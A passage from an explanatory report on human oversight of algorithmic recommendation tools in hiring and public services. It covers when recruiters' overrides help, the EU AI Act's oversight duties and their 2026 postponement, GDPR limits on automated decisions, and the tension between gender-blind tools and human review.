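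The same reviewer would reduce accuracy in an office where overrides are usually right. The recruiter who overrides ten recommendations after phone calls, and is right about nine, makes 88 correct decisions without the reviewer. With the reviewer, the average would fall to 86.5. The effort of seeking approval might also discourage some good overrides.

An employer could instead give override rights only to people with a good record. This would let people like the 10% of bail judges who did better than their tool keep overriding it. But identifying them takes a long time. If a recruiter's overrides are right 60% of the time, an employer would need about 150 overrides with known outcomes to have an 80% chance of showing, at the usual 5% significance level, that the recruiter does better than a coin toss. A recruiter who overrides the tool for 20 of every 100 candidates would have to assess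 about 750 candidates to reach that number, even if the employer could see how the rejected ones would have performed.

Testing recruiters on the files of past employees would be quicker, but it might miss the recruiters who are good at getting information over the phone, and their overrides are the ones most worth keeping.

### Human authority and European law

Letting people refuse recommendations also protects an organisation when the tool fails. Hotline staff in Allegheny County caught many faulty scores, and forcing them to follow the tool would have left more children at risk. This protection is weaker against a biased tool if people mostly follow its recommendations, as they did in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues.

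Requiring a person to decide has drawbacks too. Xu proves that, under broad conditions, some cases turn out worse if the organisation must leave them to someone whose preferences differ from its own. In other cases, giving that person the most accurate tool is worse than giving them none, as in the example with 60 candidates. These proofs show that such cases exist, but not that they are common.

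Xu cites Article 14 of the EU's AI Act as an example of a rule that keeps a person involved. The article requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to rely on it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article requires a person to make every decision afresh, so the Act leaves more room for automation than Xu's model of a strict mandate suggests.

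These duties do not yet apply to most of the tools discussed here. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The amendment, European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), attributes the postponement partly to delays in technical standards and national enforcement arrangements. It also relaxes the duty to ensure that staff understand AI, so that organisations must now take measures to support that understanding but need not guarantee a particular level.

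Under the reasoning of the SCHUFA ruling, an employer that lets recruiters reject a recommendation only in rare circumstances may also have to meet the General Data Protection Regulation's conditions for fully automated decisions.

Those rules may change. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*, a report on the May 2026 agreement, notes that the European Parliament was still working on a separate proposal to amend data-protection law. An employer planning to automate decisions should first check the current text of Article 22.

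### Group-blind tools under human oversight

Two common safeguards against discrimination, leaving gender out of a tool and keeping a person in charge, can work against each other. In the model by Gillis and colleagues, a tool that ignores gender is sure to treat men and women alike only if it decides alone. A tool that uses gender may be fairer when it advises a recruiter who exaggerates the difference between men and women. Regulators who choose the inputs and the form of oversight separately could therefore get a worse result than they intended from either rule.

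Wömmel's experiment gives this argument only limited support. The blind tool made participants act more strongly on their beliefs about gender, but it did not detectably increase discrimination against women on average. Human oversight can also help a blind tool, because a person may notice that the tool marks down graduates of women's colleges.

An employer might avoid the conflict by keeping gender out of the tool's scores and separately showing recruiters how men and women have performed in the job. This would address the mistaken belief only if recruiters believed the figures and applied them to the candidates in front of them, so the employer would need to test this approach.

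These tests require data about the groups. The 2026 amendment extends permission to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to organisations that deploy AI systems, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The European Parliament and Council note that these organisations' actions, as well as the software, can cause harmful bias. That reasoning appears to cover an employer that wants to check whether its recruiters reject recommended candidates from one ethnic group more often than those from other groups, even if the tool never uses ethnicity.
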